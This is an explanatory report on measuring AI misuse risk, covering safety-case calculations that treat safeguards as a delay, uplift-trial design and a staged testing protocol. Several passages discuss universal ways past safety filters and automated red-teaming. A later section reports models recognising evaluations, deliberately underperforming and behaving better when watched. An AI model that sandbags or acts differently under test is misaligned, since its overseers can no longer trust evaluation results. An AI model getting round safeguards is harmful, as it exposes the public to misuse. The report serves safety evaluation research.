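*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a calculation that combines capability results with refusal results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. It treats the safeguards as a delay. Someone planning harm will spend only a limited amount of time on the project, and getting past the safeguards uses up some of that time.

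The developer asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given amount of time. Answers score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's). The developer tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates, but lets them continue because bans would interrupt the work.

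This produces a curve of the time a user loses against the number of requests fulfilled. The curve is more useful here than a refusal rate, in which a refusal that delays someone by a minute counts the same as one that delays them by a month.

The calculation needs these inputs, shown with values for an abstract example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts a year | 100 |
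| D | Average harm per successful attempt | 1 unit |
| f(t) | How many people are willing to spend each length of time t | Half spend 10 weeks, half spend 20 |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | 0.1 percentage points per week |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant | 0.3 percentage points per week |
| Q | Requests a person makes per week with an unguarded assistant | 10 |
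| E(r) | Total time lost to safeguards over r requests | A tenth of a week per request |

Specialists have to estimate the first four. They estimate p_pre and Q with the help of capability evaluations, and E comes from the testers. In any scenario, the risk is the expected harm per year:

risk = attempts a year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average has to account for how long different people keep trying, so the formula weights the chance of success at each length of time by the share of people who spend that long:

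R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here R_none is the risk with no assistant and R_post is the risk with the guarded one. The uplift is the difference between them:

U = R_post − R_none

The remaining step is to find p_post, the chance of success with the guarded assistant. Making r requests takes r/Q weeks with an unguarded assistant, and the safeguards add E(r) weeks. A person therefore needs the longer time to reach the same chance of success:

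p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In the example, ten requests take one week without safeguards and two weeks with them. Someone therefore makes only as much progress in 20 weeks with safeguards as they would in 10 weeks without them.

### The example worked through

| | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 10 weeks | 1% | 3% | 1.5% |
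| Chance of success after 20 weeks | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Uplift | – | 3 | 0.75 |

With no assistant, 50 attempts have a 1 percent chance of success and 50 have a 2 percent chance, so the expected number of successes is 1.5. The unguarded assistant triples this to 4.5, an uplift of 3. Safeguards that double the time needed cut the uplift to 0.75, a reduction of three-quarters.

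The paper's equation for R_none appears to contain a misprint. Clymer and colleagues use p_pre, the success curve for the unguarded assistant, where they presumably meant p_none, which they define but don't use in any equation. In this example, the equation as printed would give an uplift of 2.25 − 4.5 = −2.25, as if releasing a guarded assistant prevented attacks.

The formula also needs a lower limit, so that p_post never falls below p_none. If safeguards quadrupled the time needed, the formula would give 1.1 successes a year, fewer than with no assistant, but people would stop using an assistant that slowed them down. Or they might keep using it only for questions where it still saved time, so some uplift could remain even if the safeguards made the assistant useless on average.

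The estimated uplift is proportional to the number of attempts a year and the harm per success, and nobody knows either with much confidence. With 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the uplift would be 7.5 successes. The safeguards would still remove three-quarters of the uplift, so that fraction is more reliable than the total.

But a developer can't judge whether removing three-quarters is enough without an estimate of the total. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. If assistants caused that whole increase and safeguards removed three-quarters of it, the risk would still be 0.6 percent, twice the starting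 figure. The extra 0.3 percentage points amount to about 300 expected deaths a year.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also recommends basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. It uses benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate a model's capability, then adjusts for the conditions of its release. A model could therefore be acceptable only with strong safeguards.

### If the safeguards suddenly fail

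Someone may discover a way past the safeguards that works for almost any request and share it. The risk doesn't jump immediately, because people still need time to finish their projects. In the example, people keep the progress they have already made and then continue at the unguarded rate, so attempts that end later gain more:

| Weeks since the failure | Expected successes, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
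| 0 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 3.75 |
| 20 or more | 4.5 |

Suppose the developer will accept an uplift of at most 2 successes a year, for a total of 3.5. The rate would reach that limit after about eight weeks. A developer that restored the safeguards within four weeks would stay below it, and the failure would add only about 0.17 expected successes overall. If the limit were an uplift of 1, the rate would pass it in less than two weeks, so a four-week response would be too slow.

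Clymer and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation in which the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct any problem within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. They acknowledge that one month is an arbitrary choice. (The code printed in the paper also seems to count progress made before the failure twice. If the simulation really worked that way, it overstated the risk, so the true delay would be longer.)

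The promise is useful only if the developer notices the failure. The example safety case assumes that the safeguards stay in place, partly because no outsider seems likely to be willing and able to remove them. But Constantin reports a failure that arose inside Anthropic, where the setting that turned off the biological-weapons filters for contractors also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had this access. When Anthropic finally searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that there were now more likely to be other failures of this kind that it didn't know about.

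### Attacks that need only a few questions

The method suits slow projects. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume that nobody succeeds faster. A delay can discourage someone whose project already takes months, but someone who needs three answers in an afternoon may be delayed by only another afternoon. A fast attack may also be over before the developer learns that its safeguards have failed. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem.

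Many shootings and stabbings probably belong in this group. For these attacks, a better starting point is the chance that at least one of a few requests gets a useful answer, which refusal tests measure more directly.

Planning assistance can cause the same difficulty even when the attack is slow. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and spend months carrying it out without asking anything more. In the example, suppose getting such a plan takes one week, including the time lost to safeguards, and the person then progresses at the unguarded rate for the remaining 9 or 19 weeks. The expected number of successes is 4.2 a year, so the safeguards remove only a tenth of the uplift. It is uncertain whether one plan can replace months of advice, and the laboratory trial of novices suggests that many people would get stuck. But a developer should find this out before relying on an estimate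 that assumes the person keeps asking questions.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can still use these assumptions if they are made conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

If a risk estimate assumes that an assistant only changes how much time an attempt takes, it is hard to ensure that the estimate errs on the side of caution. An assistant could also persuade more people to try, make a successful attack more harmful, or improve a planner's choice between two options without saving any time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examined nine cyberattack scenarios and found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, with no single factor dominant. These were tentative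 estimates from models, not observations of real attacks, but they are a good reason to doubt that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

If the guarded assistant in the example also raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150 a year, the expected successes would rise from 2.25 to about 3.4, and the uplift would be about 1.9 successes instead of 0.75. The published equations can't represent a change in attempts because they use the same number with and without the assistant.

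The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the attempts are independent, so assuming independence matters less than it seems to. Dependence does affect how successes are spread over time. If many people rely on the same way past the safeguards, there may be no successes in most years and several in one bad year. Harm per success could then be higher than usual, for example if emergency services had to deal with two disasters at once. A successful attack might also inspire imitators, which would increase the number of attempts.

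The estimate of lost time depends on testers being at least as good at getting past safeguards as the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring skilled contractors who own no shares in the developer and paying them bonuses for success. Testers may also attempt the requests in any order, while a real attacker would need particular answers at particular stages. These measures make the test conservative for the attacker considered in the paper, a novice with less than $30,000, but they provide much less assurance about an expert team.

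Better tools could also make the estimate out of date. Anthropic built an automated testing system and compared it with people who had tried to get past three generations of its biological-weapons filters in 2026. The system matched or beat the best human result in all 24 comparisons, and it took 24 to 48 hours where the human programme had taken weeks to months. Anthropic can use the system to find weaknesses first, but a developer that measured only human testers might greatly overestimate how long an attacker with similar tools would need. If the time lost in the example fell by nine-tenths, the expected number of successes would be 4.1 a year, and the safeguards would remove only about 14 percent of the uplift.

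Finally, the test requests have to resemble what attackers would ask. This is difficult when there are many routes to harm, or when dangerous questions look like ordinary research. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing harmful tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate uses, because safeguards that stop those can probably stop more obvious ones too.

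### The UK principles

The example safety case builds on a more general procedure from Britain's AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit what users can get from the system, those that keep dangerous people from using it, and those that keep the other safeguards working.
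3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new ways past the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

The first step matters because calling safeguards "robust" means little unless the developer specifies whether they have to withstand a curious teenager trying for an hour or a funded team trying for a year.

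The principles contain no pass mark, so a developer could complete all five steps and still accept weak evidence. The safety case sets one, a maximum expected harm, but to use it a developer has to guess how many people will attempt an attack. Using the two together seems sensible because outsiders can check the test results and the reasoning even if they disagree about the number of attempts.

### Anthropic's combined report

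A February 2026 report from Anthropic combines both kinds of evidence. On capability, it gives results from the 2025 trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans written with an unguarded version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25 percent for the control group. The ratio was 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards. But a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of about 70 percent, which is within the margin of error, so the trial couldn't show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. However, every participant made critical errors.

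Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report. It used automated tests to compare newer models with Opus 4 and reserved human trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards.

The safeguards described in the report include filters that check conversations as they happen and a programme that pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a way past them that works across many questions. More than 100 people a month had taken part. Anthropic had expected highly effective methods of this kind to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none that had become public, but it had taken longer than it had hoped to fix the ones its testers found privately.

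In the worked example, if safeguards failed completely on one day in five and people worked at a steady pace, the expected number of successes would rise from 2.25 to 2.7 a year. The increase would be larger if people saved their questions for those days.

Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a way around the safeguards that worked only briefly would be of limited use. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session, and said it was less confident in its safeguards if short conversations could help significantly.

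The report combines the evidence by judgement. Anthropic doesn't estimate the number of attempts or the expected harm, so readers can't work out how much weaker the safeguards would have to be to change the verdict. The company explains that test scores are hard to translate into help with a real project lasting months, which is a fair reason not to publish a precise figure. But a range would still have shown which assumptions mattered most. According to Constantin, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low after discovering that the contractors' filters had been off. The models were no more capable than before, so the correction came entirely from reassessing the safeguards.

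### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of the protection that the safety case depends on. Removing the built-in refusals takes some effort, but only once, while the guarded assistant in the example slows its users down on every request. If removal took one week of each attempt, there would be 4.2 expected successes a year. Once someone had shared an altered copy, everyone else would spend almost no time on removal, and the figure would approach 4.5.

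A developer should therefore compare the unguarded risk, R_pre, with its threshold before releasing the model, and leave a margin because people may later find better ways to use it.

Open models also affect the calculation for closed ones. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. He also cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If an open model already raised the chance of success by 0.25 percentage points a week, attackers would be expected to succeed 3.75 times a year without the new assistant. The guarded assistant would then add almost no expected successes, because an attacker would do better with the open model.

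An open release of the stronger model would add 0.75 successes to that baseline, compared with 3 if no open model existed. The smaller number could make the release look fairly safe even though the total would rise to 4.5. Developers should therefore report the total risk as well as the amount their own model adds. In its February report, Anthropic considers both by asking what the risk would be if every company had similar models and safeguards.

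Developers of open models can still try to limit what a model learns by removing dangerous material from its training data. Anthropic did some of this with Claude, but thinks a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly reverse it with further training. Society can also reduce the harm from successful attacks, for instance by detecting outbreaks sooner. If such measures halved the harm per success in the example, an open release would lead to 2.25 units of expected harm a year, still more than the original 1.5. They would have to cut the harm per success by two-thirds to get back to 1.5.

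## Designing an evaluation: lessons from comparing the cases

The studies described so far made different choices at almost every step:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Model version | Outcome | Graders | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's attack plans | 12 teams of three | Internet only | Public, guarded | Viability of the plan | Eight experts | Statistical significance |
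| Amazon's attack plans | 527 novices | Search engine | Pre-release, refusals not described | Quality and estimated success of the plan | Four to six blinded experts per plan | Four tests set in advance |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | 8–10 people per group | Basic internet | Without safeguards | Score of the plan | A consulting firm | Uplift ratio of 2.8 |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 153 novices | Internet without AI features | Filters off | Completed laboratory tasks | Blinded staff | Significance on a registered measure |
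| Esvelt's prediction test | 12 people trained in biology | Web search (two people) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Agreement with an unpublished report | Copies of the model | No threshold |
| CT-AI Benchmark | None (27 models) | Automated web search | Mostly as released | Refusals and usefulness | Tech Against Terrorism | No threshold |
| Clymer and colleagues' safety case | Hypothetical testers | Estimated risk with no assistant | Unguarded and guarded | Expected harm a year | Specialists' estimates | Maximum expected harm |

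The evaluations differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Anthropic measured an uplift ratio of 2.53 for biological plans, while RAND found no significant uplift for biological plans and Amazon found none it considered material. The gap could come from the model, its safeguards, the task or the scoring, and the published figures don't show which.

### Define the actor and the harm

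A designer can start by drafting the sentence that the result should complete. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that includes the people, the task, the kind of access they had, the size of the change with its margin of error, the comparison group and the period. The main result of the laboratory trial fits this template. Among novices given eight weeks, the share who finished three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with access to models from mid-2025 than with the internet alone. This result doesn't cover trained biologists or the models of 2026, so claims about them need other evidence.

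The definition of harm should also match the policy that the trial serves. Gupta and colleagues compared five developers' safety policies and a draft US government guideline, and only Amazon's referred to a model letting someone "reliably" produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. A trial designed to test for reliability may not measure what another company's policy covers.

A trial can test only a few of the routes an attack could take. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking specialists before the trial what each possible result would imply about the real world, and registering their answers. That makes it harder to dismiss a worrying result afterwards on the grounds that the task was unrepresentative.

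### Give the control group realistic tools

The control group should have whatever the imagined attacker would have without the new model, which by now often includes other AI models. A developer could use two control groups, one with an ordinary search engine and one with the best models that anyone can already download. Comparing the two control groups would show how much existing models have already added to the risk, and comparing the second group with the new model's users would show how much this release adds.

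People in a control group can also cheat by using the model. An interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose the true gain is 10 points, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the group given access to it. The measured gain is then only 8 points, and the trial needs about 56 percent more people to detect it. Researchers have tried restricting laptops, blocking websites, and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they cheated, so that researchers can exclude their data. Bonuses for good plans make the exercise more realistic, but they give the control group a reason to cheat.

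### Train the participants

A trial meant to rule out danger should train participants properly in using the model, because a real attacker could spend months learning to use it. Researchers can also measure each person's skill with chatbots at recruitment and spread skilled users evenly across the groups.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which other conditions to vary, such as extra software tools, more computing time for each answer, and repeated use. Testing every combination would be too expensive. For a decision about release, the most useful single condition to test is probably the best set-up a determined person could assemble, because a reassuring result with weak tools is little evidence that the model is safe with strong ones.

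The model-alone condition gives a rough idea of how much users could still gain from practice. If the model's own plan scores 9 and trained users average 7.5, users with more practice might close much of that gap.

### Test the helpful-only and released versions separately

Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 was sensibly designed. It divided 30 people into three groups and tested both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version, according to reviews by Gupta and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues. Most later trials have tested only one version. The 2024 trial found no significant uplift, but with ten people per group it could have missed a large one.

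The released version needs its own test because people's reactions to refusals matter too. Some rephrase the question, some give up, and some go back to a search engine.

Researchers should also use the same model version throughout the study. If an update reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If the update reaches only some participants, or arrives after some have finished, the trial no longer compares a single model with no model.

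### Blind the graders

Participants always know whether they have a model, and they may work harder or relax because of it. Amazon did hide which company's model it was testing, by giving it the alias FarSite. Graders are easier to blind, but removing remarks that mention the model isn't enough if its writing style remains. Researchers could ask graders to guess which plans involved a model. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed and the scores may reflect what graders think of AI.

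Polished writing can also raise a score when the plan is no better. Separate marks for accuracy, completeness and fatal errors reduce that problem.

### Fix the thresholds, then work out the sample size

A threshold determines how many people a trial needs. For two groups of equal size, the approximate formula is:

people per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (s ÷ d)²

Here d is the smallest gain worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. z₁ depends on the significance level, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gain of size d. At 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If d is 10 percent of the scale, as in Amazon's rule, and we assume s is 20 percent, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 4, or about 63 people per group.

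| Requirement | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% significance, 80% power | 63 |
| 5% significance, 95% power | 104 |
| 0.5% significance, 80% power | 107 |
| 5% split over 20 comparisons, 80% power | 120 |
| 0.5% significance, 95% power | 159 |

The first figure would fall to 16 if the standard deviation were 10 percent of the scale, and rise to 142 if it were 30 percent. A small pilot to measure the variation is therefore worth running.

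Anthropic's groups had about ten people, OpenAI's about 25, Amazon's 35 to 49, and the laboratory trial's 76 and 77. Small samples were a bigger problem for RAND, which had only twelve plans to compare.

Amazon made its generative comparison more precise by pooling two control groups. It compared 45 chemical planners who had the model with 92 who didn't, which is about as precise as having 60 in each group. With the assumed variation and a correction for 20 comparisons, the trial would still have had only a 39 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 10 percent as statistically significant. Adding participants would only partly solve this, because Amazon's rule also required the measured gain to reach 10 percent, and about half of all measurements fall below the true value by chance. A model whose true gain was exactly 10 percent would be missed at least half the time, however large the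 trial. A developer that wants to catch such a model should set the threshold for the measured gain below the level it considers dangerous.

The rows of the table with 95 percent power and 0.5 percent significance come from two proposals with different priorities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter significance level for new claims because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model, so they want at least 95 percent power and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. Their approach seems right for release decisions, because a missed danger could lead to deaths, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards. Both proposals call for confidence intervals, which let readers apply whichever standard they prefer.

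Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend using an equivalence test instead of reporting "no significant difference". An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. If the model makes no difference, a study with about 50 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the gain is below 10 percent of the scale.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold ratio as an example of the smallest effect of concern. That was impossible in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, because the control group averaged 25 percent and five times that is more than 100 percent. They also make a more useful proposal, that government AI institutes hold each study's plan in a secure register and review the methods before anyone collects data.

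### What 16 uplift researchers found difficult

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people for interviews in the summer of 2025 and published the findings in March 2026. Sixteen people agreed to take part, and they discussed 16 studies, seven of which looked at worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

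The paper sorts the difficulties by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity means that a study measures what it claims to measure. Amazon's keyword test for "interactive instruction" has weak construct validity because a bread recipe could pass it. Internal validity means that the model, and nothing else, caused the difference. This is doubtful when only the people revising with a model had four extra hours. External validity means that the result holds for other people, tasks and times. Improving one kind often weakens another. Letting people work at home for three months is more realistic than supervising them in a room for an afternoon, but it gives them more opportunity to share answers and the developer more time to change the model.

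Interviewees were particularly concerned about changes over time, partly because participants keep getting better at using language models. One complained that people mix up how well users do with a model now and how well they might do over the next few years. A trial measures current performance, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well users might do in the next few years, especially if it can't withdraw the model later.

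One interviewee proposed studying products that companies release in stages, since people who are still waiting for access form a natural control group. Such a study could be an inexpensive way to measure productivity, but it probably couldn't measure attack planning, because nobody observes the plans.

### Harmless tasks as substitutes

Harmless tasks would avoid most of the ethical problems, provided that uplift on them predicts uplift on harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring every task on 18 features, including its complexity, the expertise and tools it requires, and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns the features of two tasks into a similarity score, S. Another formula estimates the chance that the harmless task is a valid substitute:

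chance of validity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁S))

The constants b₀ and b₁ would come from data on many pairs of tasks. Nobody has collected the data, so the paper uses made-up values of 0.75 and 1.59. With these values, a pair with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88 percent chance of being valid, but a pair with no similarity has a 68 percent chance, so the example isn't reassuring. The similarity formula, as printed, also doesn't give two identical tasks a fixed score.

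The standard for validity is unclear too. In the main text, a substitute must explain more than 25 percent of the variation in the outcome, which requires a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, though it explains only about 6 percent of the variation. Checking even the stricter standard would take about 29 pairs of tasks, and each pair needs two measurements of uplift. Researchers have published far fewer trials than that.

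Checking a substitute task also requires measuring uplift on the harmful task, which substitutes are meant to avoid. This is less of an obstacle for written planning, because organisations already run such trials with vetted participants. They could ask the same people to plan a festival too, then compare the uplift on the two tasks. A mismatch could show that the harmless task understates how much a model helps an isolated attacker, since festival planners can ask colleagues for help and don't have to hide.

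### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Human trials can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + … + bₙ × scoreₙ

Researchers would fit the coefficients using models already tested in human trials. They would then run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction crossed a threshold.

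There are too few results so far to fit an equation relating benchmark scores to uplift. The paper's review lists uplift ratios for three models in one of Anthropic's trials, 2.5 for Opus 4, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7. An equation with three coefficients will normally fit three results perfectly, even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift. The ratios also vary between trials. An earlier trial of the same kind of planning, reported when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, gave a ratio of 2.1.

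More trials would help, but the prediction would still be least reliable for models more capable than any in the data, which are the models developers most need it for. Benchmarks that models have nearly mastered can't measure further improvement. The equation also relies on people using the next model the way they used the last one.

### How soon a trial dates

Two RAND studies of cyberattacks show how badly that assumption can fail. They tested people and newer models on the same tasks only months apart, although neither study concerns physical harm.

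*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that gave 157 people security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models from 2025. Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed whole attacks, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges with or without it. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them get started more than finish. Half the people with AI had requests refused, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

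RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Less than a month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs, had solved each challenge in under an hour. It used two Claude models available by April and cost under $20 in total, and the person supervising it needed almost no expertise.

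The follow-up had no control group, and it both used newer models and let them act autonomously, so it can't show how much each change mattered. The challenges also had no defenders. Still, anyone who read only the first study in June would have had a badly outdated idea of what a novice could do.

An agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely in software, but someone planning physical harm still has to do the physical work, so a laboratory trial may stay relevant for longer than a cyberattack trial. A trial of written plans may not, because a newer agent could produce the whole plan. An easy way to check for this is to repeat the model-alone condition whenever a new model appears. Evaluators should also reset the test environment each time, since one of RAND's agents used progress that a different model had left behind.

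### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some models can now recognise evaluations and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the test results couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. In one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9 percent of transcripts contained such remarks, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The model may have recognised the test in more transcripts than that, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

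This evidence comes mostly from tests of whether models behave well, not from trials of attack planning. But *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that in capability tests, a model may deliberately underperform or exploit its knowledge that it is being tested. In an uplift trial, deliberate underperformance would make the model look less useful, and therefore safer, than it is. In a refusal test, a model that detects the test might look safer than it is because it refuses more often than it would with a real user.

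Models may be less likely to detect a test in uplift trials than in benchmarks because real people ask the questions in their own words, but dozens of participants working on the same invented scenario could make the test detectable. Evaluators can make conversations look more like ordinary use, monitor the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and run the same harmless planning task with and without obvious signs of a test. A clear difference between the two versions would be a reason to distrust the results of the evaluation that uses harmful requests. If there is no difference, some doubt remains because the model may treat harmful requests differently.

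*The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training models against covert misbehaviour reduced it but also made them more aware of their situation. The models may therefore have behaved better partly because they recognised the test. The same could happen when a developer retrains a model after a bad result and tests it again.

### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 items that a developer should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They cover the threat, the test and its grading, how testers got the best performance from the model, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. The items include which safeguards were active, how well graders agreed, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers can omit dangerous details if they show them to an independent body and publish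 that body's statement.

STREAM covers only how an evaluation is reported, so a badly designed test could satisfy it. Its main criteria also don't cover uplift trials, and an appendix gives only preliminary guidance on them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three reports that developers had published that spring, before the standard existed. Gupta and colleagues write that none of the reports met all the criteria.

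Better reporting of uplift trials would prevent simple mistakes. In their review of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2024 evaluation as having no control group, but a table in the same paper lists it as a randomised trial of 100 people.

Some results should be protected. A chart of the weapon types and stages where a model helps most is useful to a developer, but it could also show an attacker where to begin. Test questions can leak into the training data of later models, and methods for getting past refusals are dangerous as long as they work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI evaluators, suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted institutions and the model's developer. The public could then see the overall gain in each domain with its margin of error, while a government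 institute checked the results for each stage.

Someone outside the company has to choose or approve the trusted reader, or secrecy could protect the developer as easily as the public. Before a trial begins, researchers who work with developers can also negotiate the right to publish the results. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended this, though how much a researcher can demand depends on how badly they need the company's access or money.

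### The missing trial of conventional attacks

The reviews by Gupta and colleagues and by Vaccaro and colleagues list no controlled uplift trials on shootings, stabbings or ordinary explosives. Gupta and colleagues reviewed only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues set out to cover harmful tasks in general and found only CBRN and cyber ones. An unpublished trial on these attacks may exist, since three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were never expected to be published.

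Copying Amazon's design would not work well. If people with a search engine already average 8 out of 10, the model can raise the average by at most 2 points, and the trial may show almost no effect even if the model saves an attacker weeks. The attacker's time, confidence and decision to go ahead may matter more than the quality of the plan. A written plan for a simple attack would also be closer to something a person could use, which makes the trial harder to justify. Harmless tasks with a deadline and refusal tests of the released chatbot seem a better place to start.

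### A staged protocol

Running a large trial for every model is impractical. The sequence below uses cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones. It is a proposal based on the cases, and no organisation seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Screen cheaply.** Run question benchmarks on a helpful-only version, with automated marking. Persaud and colleagues found in preliminary work that an automated grader matched human experts, but people should still check a sample. If the model is near the top of the scale, count the result as positive, because the benchmark can no longer show how capable the model is.
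2. **Test planning automatically.** Have the model plan whole projects alone, with the tools an attacker could get. Use harmless projects with measurable outcomes, and give a smaller restricted set of harmful ones to vetted graders. AI agents can also play the participants in a rehearsal, which may expose a badly designed task before anyone recruits people.
3. **Run a human trial if the screening is positive.** Use Amazon's three groups and add a fourth that revises its plans without the model. Include the model alone for comparison. Until the results arrive, treat the model as dangerous.
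4. **Test the safeguards.** Give the released version to persistent testers, and pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones. The results can then go into a risk estimate of the kind Clymer and colleagues propose.
5. **Retest after mitigation.** Use new participants and a new scenario, with the same thresholds.

The early stages need low thresholds for flagging a model, because a dangerous model that they clear never reaches a human trial. If screening catches 95 percent of dangerous models and the human trial catches 80 percent of those, together they catch 76 percent. Raising the power of the trial to 95 percent brings the total to about 90 percent. Developers should also run an occasional human trial on a model that screening cleared, to learn how often the screening is wrong.

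If a developer adds new filters after an evaluation finds a problem, it needs to repeat only the safeguard test, because filters don't change the model's underlying capability. If it retrains the model to remove dangerous knowledge, it should repeat the capability tests as well. Using a new scenario in the retest matters most after retraining of the kind Amazon used, because the model may have learned only to handle the original questions.

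The retest may also need to be larger than the original trial. With the variation assumed earlier, if the remedy has removed the gain completely, 50 people per group are enough to show that it is below 10 percent of the scale. If a gain of 5 percent remains, showing this as reliably takes about 200 people per group.
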